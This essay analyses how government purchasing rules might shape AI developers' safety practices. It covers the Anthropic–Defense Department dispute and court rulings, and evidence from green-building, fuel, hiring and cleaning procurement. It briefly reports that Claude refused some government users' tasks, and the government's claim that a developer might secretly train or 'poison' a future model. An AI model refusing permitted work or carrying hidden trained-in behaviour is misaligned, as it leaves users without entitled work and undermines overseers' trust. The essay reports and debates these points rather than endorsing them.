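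Schoemaker cites FedRAMP as a precedent. Under it, an outside auditor assesses a single cloud product and the government decides whether to approve it. This has worked better than auditing whole companies. A language model is also a product, so the same approach would suit tests of a model's behaviour, provided the auditor repeats them after updates. However, a product audit would not show how well the developer protects its model weights or whether it reports incidents, because those depend on the company's practices.

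### Has any AI product failed a check?

It is unclear whether any agency has refused, suspended or terminated an AI product under the White House memo on unbiased AI. A refusal could easily go unnoticed, since an agency that dislikes one model can order another. Anthropic lost federal business in 2026, but in a dispute over its limits on military use, not because it failed a test of truthfulness or neutrality.

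The best-known complaint concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In August 2025 the consumer group Public Citizen and other organisations asked the Office of Management and Budget to keep Grok out of federal agencies. They cited its false and antisemitic output, including a reference to itself as "MechaHitler", and argued that the chatbot was incompatible with the president's order on unbiased AI. Advocacy groups repeated the demand in early 2026, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. It is unclear whether the office ever formally ruled on these complaints.

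The first complaint came more than three months before the memo, so agencies could not yet enforce the memo's contract terms. Those terms might not have settled the matter anyway, because the memo does not say how many false answers make a model non-compliant. An official who agreed with Public Citizen would still have to choose a threshold, and xAI could reply with a long list of correct answers.

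## When the buyer asks for fewer safeguards

Buyers can also use contracts to remove safeguards. In the best-documented case so far, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its last two limits on military use of Claude and blacklisted the company when it refused. Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

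### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department had already given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks, according to the August 2026 ruling on the dispute by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's limits on military use were in force at the time, and nobody treated them as a security problem.

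That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a term allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, the use of weapons that kill without a human decision).

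On January 9, 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was exchanging draft contract language with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. In March, a GSA draft proposed similar wording for that agency's own contracts.

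Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise the department would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

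On February 27, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Defense Department would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation and forbade anyone doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, his order would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed this wider ban.

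Hegseth signed the formal designations under two statutes on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. On March 5, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the two statutes must be filed in different courts.

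| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on defence technology | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Type of risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of the products or their data |
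| Court | District court in San Francisco | Court of appeals in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27 | Designation lawful by 2–1, September 25 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on March 26, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to do the same for the other designation. The D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the supply of military AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. MeriTalk reported that, under the two decisions, defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and other agencies could keep buying it.

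In her August ruling, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric in their posts, and Michael had written in his risk memo that the danger grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin also held that § 3252 concerns covert acts such as sabotage, so a supplier that openly insists on a contract term isn't an adversary under it. The procedure was also defective, because the department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating with the company.

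The government also changed its account of the risk. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic responded with evidence that it can't access, change or switch off a model once the department has deployed it, and the government never rebutted that evidence. A week later Michael discussed only the risk from updates, and the government eventually argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin wasn't persuaded, because the department and its cloud suppliers test each new model and the department decides when to deploy it. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she confirmed that the department may choose another vendor.

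The D.C. Circuit case depended largely on two words in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that manipulation, like the acts listed before it, requires a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. They read "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control", according to the account of Anthropic's later petition in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but thought them irrelevant.

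The majority focused on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude. It also considered evidence that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation abroad (Stanciuc, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The judges therefore found it reasonable to fear that a future Claude might refuse to work in the middle of an operation. They also found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. The department had not given the advance notice that the law requires, but the majority considered this harmless (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026).

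Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as requiring the same malicious intent as the older one, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). At the May hearing, she had said that she saw no evidence of maliciousness and that the designation was "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

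The majority's reading is plausible on the text alone, but it covers a very wide range of conduct. Developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, which this definition counts as "manipulating" them. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk. If the law reaches this far, the main limit on its use is the secretary's judgment.

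The courts also interpreted the same incidents differently. The appeals court counted Claude's refusals against Anthropic. Lin found no evidence that the CDC blamed malice or carelessness when Claude refused its prompts, or that it was unhappy with Anthropic's fix. On the operation abroad, she found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive, speaking with a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

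### Rehearing, and what the ban covers now

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either with the same three judges or with the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA. The petition also challenged the lack of notice and the finding that the designation wasn't retaliation. Anthropic warned that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the petition on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026).

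The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but the dissent and the conflict with San Francisco probably help Anthropic's chances.

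For now, the department can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, including as a subcontractor. Contractors don't have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. The rest of the government can still buy from Anthropic while Lin's injunction blocks the other designation and the wider ban. The District Court cited news reports from April that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) were deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so its reported use of Mythos makes the claim of an intolerable risk harder to believe.

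### Who should decide what a military model may do?

The department's strongest argument is that it needs reliable tools in combat. Commanders plan around the tools they have, and one that might fail to carry out a lawful order can get people killed. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the procedure would be absurd during a missile attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that the vendor of a mission-critical product creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. There is also a democratic argument that voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not a company's chief executive.

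The department denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the limits would have barely restricted the department in practice. But the two sides could still disagree about who decides unclear cases, such as a drone that a human launches but doesn't steer.

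Anthropic argued that a lawful use can still be unsafe. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

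The autonomy limit seems easier to defend as a supplier's decision. It's mostly a claim about what the product can do, which the department could test, and manufacturers routinely warn customers against uses their products can't handle. The surveillance limit depends more on a political judgment that the law is outdated, and a company has a weaker claim to make that judgment for an elected government. But a company can still decline to sell something. The department's arguments justify choosing another supplier, which Anthropic accepted the department could do. They are a much weaker justification for telling contractors to stop dealing with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

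### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised these concerns. Hegseth's January policy covered every AI contract, so a rival that signed afterwards presumably accepted "any lawful use" in some form, though its contract may contain other terms. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, and the deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he had just lost the business to a competitor and was not a neutral judge.

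A developer that accepts "all lawful uses" could keep some protection in at least three ways:

- The contract could mention surveillance and weapons but only repeat current law. The protection would then disappear if the law changed.
- The contract could forbid a use whatever the law says. This is what Anthropic asked for, and the department refused.
- The developer could train the model to refuse, or put a filter in front of it. This would work even if nobody enforced the contract, but it is also the kind of control that the D.C. Circuit majority treated as a potential risk.

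It is unclear which of these limits, if any, OpenAI, Google and xAI have in their defence agreements. It is therefore unproven that all three gave up what Anthropic kept, or that OpenAI obtained the same limits in different words.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and four technology trade associations also filed in support, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their support doesn't show what the employees' companies or the associations' members signed.

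### Contract wording or the model itself

The department demanded a change in contract language. The two limits were purely contractual, so if Anthropic dropped them, that would not have changed whether the model helped with or refused a request for a prohibited kind of surveillance.

| Change | What it affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Looser usage policy for defence work | Contract | In force by January 2026 |
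| Dropping all limits except two | Contract | Anthropic agreed in talks, but the talks failed |
| Dropping the last two limits | Contract | Anthropic refused |
| Fewer refusals in Claude Gov | Model | In use since March 2025, before the demand |
| Fix for the CDC's refused prompts | Unclear | Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem |
| Rivals' defence models | Unclear | No comparison with their commercial models |

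In court the government shifted its attention to the model, arguing that Anthropic could secretly train a future version to follow the company's "moral and policy judgments", whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the department's terms would not have prevented the designation. The argument also means that no contract wording could fully settle the dispute. The department would need either to trust the developer or to test each version well enough that trust was unnecessary.

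Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the dispute changed how it trained later models. A more permissive Claude would not prove that it did, since Anthropic revised its own safety policy in the week of the ultimatum and could have had other reasons for loosening the model. A rival developer that saw what happened to Anthropic might quietly train its next defence model to refuse fewer requests, and the change would probably never appear in a public document.

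### Where the pressure came from

The contract itself was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue projected over a full year, was $14 billion in February 2026. The full $200 million would have been about 1.4% of that if the department had paid it all in one year, or 0.7% a year if it had spread the payments evenly over the two years.

The threatened exclusion would have cost Anthropic far more than the contract was worth. Anthropic told the District Court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If "multiple" means at least two, the threatened loss was at least ten times the maximum value of the contract. Anthropic had an interest in giving a high figure, but Lin noted that the government had not rebutted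 it. The government pointed out that the company's valuation had risen since the ban, which Lin attributed to her injunction. The exclusion still in force is narrower than the one Anthropic used for its estimate, so the actual loss should be smaller.

Most of the pressure came from the government's power over other companies. An ordinary buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can only withdraw its own business. The Defense Department could also make its contractors choose between using Claude and doing military work, and for a while it claimed it could make them give up all business with Anthropic to keep that work. The share of a developer's revenue that comes from government is a poor measure of this pressure.

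Even so, Anthropic refused. Under the simple model of a developer's choice, complying should have been easy, because deleting two contract terms costs almost no money and doesn't change the product for private customers. But the model omits what Anthropic thought it would lose by abandoning limits it had publicly called essential. The company said that dropping them would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. A developer without such a public position might have accepted quickly.

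Whether the buyer pushed for more or fewer safeguards depended on who led it. The department had used Claude under stricter terms and praised it. It then demanded fewer limits because its political leadership wanted them gone, although no contracting officer had reported that the limits interfered with a mission. A later secretary could use the same powers to demand more safeguards, at least if the D.C. Circuit's reading survives.

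The risk to other developers depends largely on which court was right about the government's motive. If Lin was right that the government was punishing public criticism, a company might keep similar limits by negotiating quietly. If the D.C. Circuit was right that the refusal itself caused the designation, any developer that insists on a limit the Pentagon rejects risks the same exclusion, even if it negotiates quietly.

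## What purchasing rules did to suppliers in other markets

GSA's clause took effect only in October 2026, so it is too early to measure its impact on developers. Older purchasing rules on buildings, vehicles, hiring and cleaning have been in place for years, and researchers have compared people and companies covered by those rules with similar ones that were not. The results range from a clear spillover to almost no effect.

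### Green buildings in California

*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) tested whether private builders followed a requirement that applied only to a city's own buildings. In the 2000s, several California cities required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED). The US Green Building Council, a nonprofit, launched LEED in 1998. Buildings earn a certificate by collecting enough points for features that range from bike racks to the clean-up of a polluted site.

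Private builders did not have to follow these rules. The extra design work and documentation cost roughly $30,000 for the median project, on top of any more expensive materials. But builders could benefit from certification, since several studies found that certified buildings rented for 3–5% more.

The data cover 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008. Simcoe and Toffel counted the private buildings that owners registered for certification, and the architects, contractors and other professionals who passed the LEED exam. They stopped at 2008 partly because governments were starting to regulate private green building, including through a statewide policy that took effect in August 2009.

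Forty California cities had some kind of green building policy by 2008. The researchers left seven of them out of the main comparison because those cities also imposed requirements on private builders, and a builder obeying the law would have looked like one following the city's example. They also left out Los Angeles, San Diego, San Jose and San Francisco because no city without a policy was comparable to them.

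The remaining cities with a rule were still unusual. They averaged about 144,000 residents, against 25,000 in other cities, and their residents drove more Toyota Priuses, a hybrid car whose ownership served as a rough measure of green preferences. Simcoe and Toffel therefore grouped cities by population and Prius ownership, and compared them only within each group. Three more cities had no match, which left 26 with a rule and 180 without. After matching, cities with and without a rule did not differ significantly in income, education, construction activity or votes on environmental ballot measures. Matching can't remove unmeasured differences, such as a mayor who privately lobbies local builders.

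### Did private builders follow?

Purchasing rules probably did affect suppliers in other markets, though the evidence is weaker for the cities that adopted the rules than for neighboring cities. The table gives the main estimates.

| Comparison | Private buildings registered | Professionals accredited |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a rule and their matches: extra total for each year since adoption | 2.1 | 9.2 (weaker evidence) |
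| Neighbouring cities and their matches: extra total for each year since adoption | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| Cities with a rule, before and after: extra growth in the yearly count | 1.1 (not significant) | 3.6 (not significant) |
| Neighbouring cities, before and after: extra growth in the yearly count | 0.05 | 0.24 |

At an estimated 2.1 extra buildings a year, a city whose rule was three years old had about six more registered private buildings than the cities it was matched with. Simcoe and Toffel describe the effect as a 30% increase, which is one year's extra buildings divided by the average total of 7.4 over the whole period. The rules also added about 0.56 government buildings a year, so there were nearly four extra private buildings for each extra government one.

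The before-and-after rows come from a stricter test that compares each city with its own past, which removes every permanent difference between cities. For the cities with a rule, the estimate stays positive, but the plausible range runs from slightly below zero to about 2.6. With only 26 such cities, a real effect could easily fail to show up clearly. Part of the 2.1 may also reflect something about these cities that the matching did not account for.

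Simcoe and Toffel matched 80 cities that had no purchasing rule but bordered a city with one to 291 other cities. Green building increased in the neighbouring cities, and the increase is significant in both kinds of test, though small, at about one additional building every seven years for each city. Faster permits for green projects could explain an increase inside the city with the rule, but not across its border.

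The neighbour results have a weakness too, because professionals in the neighbouring cities were already earning accreditation faster than those in the matched cities before the rules took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public discussion before adoption may explain this, since an architect who reads about a coming rule might take the exam early. But it could also mean that green building was spreading across the whole area regardless of the rules. The private registrations show no such early difference, so they are the better evidence.

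The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* (2013), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the paper, reported that LEED spread nearly twice as fast in cities with a green-building purchasing rule.

### Why private builders followed

Simcoe and Toffel favor the explanation that a city's promise to build green breaks a deadlock. Builders don't want to pay for green buildings until local architects and contractors know how to make them, and architects don't want to study for the green-building exam until builders ask for such buildings. A city that promises to build several gives architects a reason to study, and private builders can then hire those architects too.

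The evidence didn't support two other explanations. If the rules had worked by making people aware of LEED, a green building standard, the effect should have been larger in greener cities, where more customers would have liked the standard. If the rules had worked by making existing suppliers cheaper, the effect should have been larger in small cities, where suppliers face little competition and can't spread their costs over many projects. The effect wasn't larger in either kind of city.

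A deadlock is only possible if each side responds to the other, which is hard to test because anything that makes a city greener will raise both numbers. Simcoe and Toffel needed an "instrumental variable", something that changed the supply of professionals near a city without otherwise affecting its builders. They used the rules of cities 25 to 50 miles away, because architects work across a region while a city hall's influence is mostly local.

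The test covered 244 cities with more than 20,000 residents and no rule of their own. Doubling the number of accredited professionals within 25 miles led to about 0.4 more registered private buildings per city. In the reverse test, which used the total number of new buildings as the instrument, each registered private building led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city.

The data can't prove the assumptions behind these estimates. For instance, a property company might copy a green city hall 30 miles away without any help from an architect. Simcoe and Toffel also say that the two effects, even if real, are necessary but not sufficient for a deadlock.

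They also warn against extending the result to markets where the government's share is small, where the investment has few direct benefits, or where the standard is already mature. In their case, governments accounted for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, certification brought builders direct benefits, and LEED was only just becoming the dominant standard. They did not measure whether the extra certified buildings saved energy.

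### Government cars and public fuel pumps

*Building out alternative fuel retail infrastructure* (Corts, 2010) found a similar effect in the market for E85, a fuel made of 85% ethanol and 15% petrol that only "flex-fuel" vehicles can burn. Drivers have little reason to want such a car if no station sells E85, and stations have little reason to sell it if nobody has the car. Federal and state rules required many government fleets to buy flex-fuel or other alternative-fuel vehicles.

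Corts compared 567 counties in six Midwestern states, allowing for differences in population, income, local fuel prices and the density of petrol stations. In his account of the research for Resources, *Flex Fuel Vehicles and Alternative Fuel Infrastructure*, he estimates that one additional E85 station opened for every 100 to 170 flex-fuel vehicles in government fleets. Fleet managers might have bought these cars because E85 was already on sale nearby, which would reverse cause and effect. To address this, he used the overall size of each county's government fleet, which is unlikely to depend on where drivers can buy ethanol.

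The additional stations were also meant to encourage private drivers to buy flex-fuel cars, but Corts's data provide little evidence on whether they did.

The policy was easy to follow because a flex-fuel car usually costs the same as the ordinary version and also runs on petrol, so agencies could buy one before any nearby station sold E85. If the cars had needed a special fuel from the start, agencies might have built their own depots. Corts gives the example of natural gas buses, which often refuel at depots closed to the public, so private drivers don't benefit from them. Similarly, private customers may gain little from safety work on an edition of a language model sold only to government.

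### Hiring practices that outlasted the contract

Both those studies concern private customers while the public rule was in force. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) examined what suppliers did after they stopped selling to the government.

Executive Order 11246, from 1965, required federal contractors to take active steps against discrimination in employment. A firm with at least 50 employees and a contract worth at least $50,000 had to write a plan for each workplace and update it every year. It had to identify jobs in which it employed fewer minority workers than their share of the qualified local workforce would suggest, and make a "good faith" effort to close the gap. The duty covered all the firm's workplaces, including those that did no government work, so it applied to the firm's private business directly rather than through spillover.

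Miller used employers' annual reports to the government on the make-up of their workforce from 1978 to 2004. He compared about 36,000 workplaces that became contractors and later stopped being contractors with about 162,000 that never held a contract. Before the first contract, the Black share of employees followed the same trend in both groups. In the five years after the first contract, that share rose by about 0.8 percentage points more at the contractors, from an average of 13.5%.

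The share kept rising after the contracts ended, by another 0.8 points over five years. The workplaces shrank after losing contractor status, so the hiring change did not simply track government spending. Miller also checked whether firms were keeping up the practice in case they won another contract. Firms that later won one kept it up no more than firms that did not.

His explanation is that contractors had paid for better ways to judge applicants, such as personnel specialists, job tests and links with schools, and kept using them because they were useful. He doesn't have direct evidence of this for each firm, and he can't rule out that managers changed their minds about the workers they had hired.

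Kurtulus, an economist who used one of the same data sets, found a much smaller effect in 2016. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, summarises her estimate as an effect of less than 0.1 percentage points that disappeared as soon as four years after a firm became a contractor. She compared contractors with non-contractors, and counted firms that had lost their contracts as non-contractors. Miller argues that this hides much of the effect if former contractors keep their new habits.

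Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule raises some practice by three points at current contractors and that former contractors keep two of those points. If half of the non-contractors are former contractors, the non-contractor average is one point higher than it would be without the rule, so comparing current contractors with non-contractors shows an effect of two points instead of three. The same problem would arise if someone treated Anthropic, after its loss of federal business, as a developer that purchasing rules never affected.

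The hiring rule worked despite little enforcement. By 2001 the government had barred only 43 of the more than 500,000 companies that had held federal contracts, and in 2004 officials reviewed about 1% of covered workplaces. Many contractors did not meet the defence cybersecurity clauses, by contrast. One possible reason for the difference is that officials enforcing the hiring rule already had a yearly count of each large employer's workforce, so a low number was easy to spot. The increases were also larger at firms with several workplaces, which were more likely to face a review, so the reviews probably mattered.

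### Where suppliers barely reacted

Swedish public bodies often attach environmental requirements to their cleaning contracts. *Using Public Procurement to Implement Environmental Policy* (Lundberg, Marklund and colleagues, 2015) studied 337 purchases of cleaning services from 2009 and 2010, which drew 4,699 bids. It sorted 28 green requirements into six groups, including ecolabelled products, limits on chemicals and cleaner vehicles, and compared purchases with and without each kind of requirement.

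They reasoned that an effective requirement would burden suppliers, so some of the less green ones would not bid. Most requirements had no such effect. The main exception was the environmental management system, a formal way for a company to manage its environmental impact. Contracts that required one received about a fifth fewer bids. But such a system concerns how a company organises itself, and is weak evidence of how much it pollutes. A requirement that AI developers have a safety framework could have the same weakness.

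Requirements on management systems and on chemicals also made bids more likely to fail the buyer's formal checks. Lundberg and colleagues think some bidders misunderstood what the buyer wanted, or explained their practices badly. Buyers signalled in only 10% of the purchases that anyone would monitor the green terms after award. Bids in those purchases were more likely to pass, perhaps because suppliers took the terms more seriously.

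The researchers conclude that the green requirements generally did not lead suppliers to adapt, possibly because the requirements weren't strict enough. This is a reasonable reading but not the only one, because they observed bids and not what the cleaners did. A company that switched to a milder detergent at no extra cost would have bid the same as before. Still, *Market Response to Environmental Policy Via Public Procurement*, which examines Swedish cleaning contracts under two sets of regulations, also concludes that it is doubtful whether green requirements influence bids enough to work as policy.

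Green purchasing has worked better elsewhere. *The Greener, the Better?* (Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida, 2024) studied US companies that won contracts under a programme for sustainable products. It used a form of difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at unaffected companies from the change at affected ones. Winning green contracts reduced a company's emissions relative to its size, and the reduction lasted. The study found no sign that the programme had merely picked greener companies, or that the government sales displaced private ones. Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida think the programme's requirements led companies to spend more on research and development, which a cleaning firm had no reason to do if it could comply by using the right detergent.

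Research on procurement and innovation shows positive effects overall, but the evidence is rather weak. What Works Growth's *Public procurement Rapid evidence review* lists seven studies that all found some positive effect, but only one scores 4 on a five-point scale of rigour and four score 2. In the strongest study, the policy led firms to adopt innovations that were new to them but not new to the market. If that holds for AI, a purchasing rule is more likely to bring slower developers up to existing practice than to produce a better kind of safety test.

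### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, shares some features with the markets where rules worked. The conditions in the table are inferences from a few markets. No study has varied them one at a time, so it is unclear which are necessary.

| Condition | Evidence | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The government is a large customer | It paid for about a quarter of maintenance and repair construction | No for model sales, possibly yes for outside testing |
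| Private customers gain from the change | Certified buildings charged higher rents | Yes for security and reliability, much less for protection of outsiders |
| Everyone can refer to one emerging standard | Most of the California rules named LEED | Mostly no, except in cloud security |
| Each side is waiting for the other to invest | Builders and architects, drivers and fuel stations | Plausible for outside evaluators |
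| Private customers can use what the rule pays for | Fuel stations were open to everyone | Yes for shared weights and tests, often no for filters and hosting |
| The rule demands more than suppliers already do | Swedish cleaning requirements perhaps did not | No for model cards, yes for some tests and notices |
| Compliance leaves something worth keeping | Hiring practices survived the end of contracts | Yes for automated tests, no for one-off reports |

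Frontier AI seems clearly to fall short on the size of government sales, since the public share of a leading developer's revenue is probably small. Simcoe and Toffel warned about this situation. In the ethanol case, however, what mattered to a station owner was the government's share of demand for E85, not its share of all cars on the road. The equivalent for AI could be the government's share of demand for independent safety testing.

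In an invented example, an evaluation company needs $4 million of work a year to keep a team that tests models for cyber risks. Banks and insurers would order $3 million of tests if the team existed, but none of them will pay alone to set it up. A $1 million government order is enough to start the team, even if the government buys only 1% of the developers' output. The banks can then ask developers for results from the same team.

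Agencies would have to buy those tests from outside firms for this to work. Assessments that the government runs itself may be good for the agencies, but they don't train testers whom a bank could hire. The cities that Simcoe and Toffel studied probably could not have spread LEED if they had employed all the architects themselves.

Private demand is a harder problem because private buyers benefit little from some AI safeguards. The owner of a certified building collects the higher rent, but a bank gains very little if its chatbot refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, and it might lose something if the same safeguard blocks its own staff. Banks do have strong reasons to want secure data, accurate answers and warning of changes to the model. Purchasing rules therefore seem more likely to spread practices that protect the customer than those that protect everyone else, even though the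 second kind addresses the risks that many AI safety researchers worry about most.

A private buyer also needs a short way to ask for what the government asks for. A builder could write "LEED silver" in a contract, but no such label exists for a well-tested language model, and federal, state and European buyers ask for different documents. FedRAMP approval comes closest because it is easy to cite, but it covers security, so it would do little for a bank that wants to know how a model behaves. IIIEE, an environmental economics institute at Lund University, found in a report that green purchasing has a greater impact when buyers combine it with labelling schemes and talks with industry.

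Miller's results give some reason to hope that a safety practice will outlast the contract when a developer complies by building something. If it sets up automated tests of each new model to satisfy the Energy Department, running them after the contract ends would cost little, and its engineers may have come to rely on them. A seven-day notice creates nothing the developer could keep using, so it would probably stop sending the notice as soon as it could. AI tests may become outdated faster than hiring methods, though, since a test that was hard for last year's model may be useless for the next one.

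A purchasing rule can also spread the wrong standard. Simcoe and Toffel could not tell whether the city rules had locked California into LEED instead of its main rival, the federal Energy Star label, or whether LEED was winning anyway. They saw a particular danger in standards written by companies hoping to avoid stricter regulation. AI developers design many of the tests that buyers would find easiest to adopt, and evaluators who have trained their staff on a weak test would have a reason to defend it.

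## Why the effect is hard to separate from voluntary commitments

Researchers could study California's green building rules because many similar cities had none. An unaffected group is much harder to find in AI, because most leading developers want government customers, have signed safety commitments and face new laws. When one of them tests its models more, any of these could be a reason.

### Four outcomes for one developer

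Suppose an evaluator scores a developer's safety practices from 0 to 100. In a given year, the developer could face a purchasing rule, a voluntary commitment, both or neither. The scores here are invented:

| | No commitment | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| No purchasing rule | 40 | 55 |
| Purchasing rule | 46 | 58 |

Nobody can observe all four scores, because the developer is in only one of these situations at a time. If it starts with neither a purchasing rule nor a voluntary commitment and ends with both, a before-and-after study finds that its score rose 18 points, from 40 to 58. The purchasing rule alone would have added 6 points (46 − 40). When a commitment is already in place, the rule adds only 3 (58 − 55), perhaps because the developer had already promised some of the tests that the contract requires.

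All three numbers are correct, but they answer different questions:

- 18 points is what the rule and the commitment achieved together, if nothing else changed.
- 6 points is what a government could expect from a rule if the developer had promised nothing.
- 3 points is what the government would lose by dropping the rule while the commitment stayed in place.

The US is closest to the 3-point case because the largest developers signed commitments two years before the executive order on unbiased AI. In that case, crediting the rule with all 18 points would overstate its contribution sixfold.

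The commitment alone adds 15 points and the rule alone adds 6, but together they add 18 rather than 21. The 3-point difference comes from work that either instrument would have produced on its own, and there is no fact about which one deserves the credit. An analyst could average the rule's contribution alone (6 points) and its contribution on top of the commitment (3 points), giving the rule 4.5 points and the commitment 13.5, but that is only a convention for sharing credit.

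The procurement rule and the voluntary commitment could also strengthen each other. If officials used the contract to check whether the developer kept its commitment, the score with both might be 65 instead of 58. The rule would then add 10 points to the score with the commitment alone, more than it adds by itself.

The table also assumes that the developer would have made the commitment anyway. If it signed only to please a government customer, it would have stayed at 40 without the government's purchases, so the purchases would account for all 18 points. A study that held the commitment fixed would miss most of that effect.

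### The same few companies do both

Estimating the four scores by comparing developers would require some developers in each situation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) lists 16 companies that signed safety commitments with the Biden administration. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which offered their models to federal agencies almost free in 2025, were all in the July 2023 group. Of the six companies that signed a new White House accord in September 2026, only xAI was not on the earlier list.

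xAI is the closest example of a large developer with government business but no White House commitment before 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which rates how much developers disclose, gave it only 14 out of 100. Because xAI is a single company and differs from its rivals in many other ways, its low score is at most weak evidence that commitments matter more than contracts.

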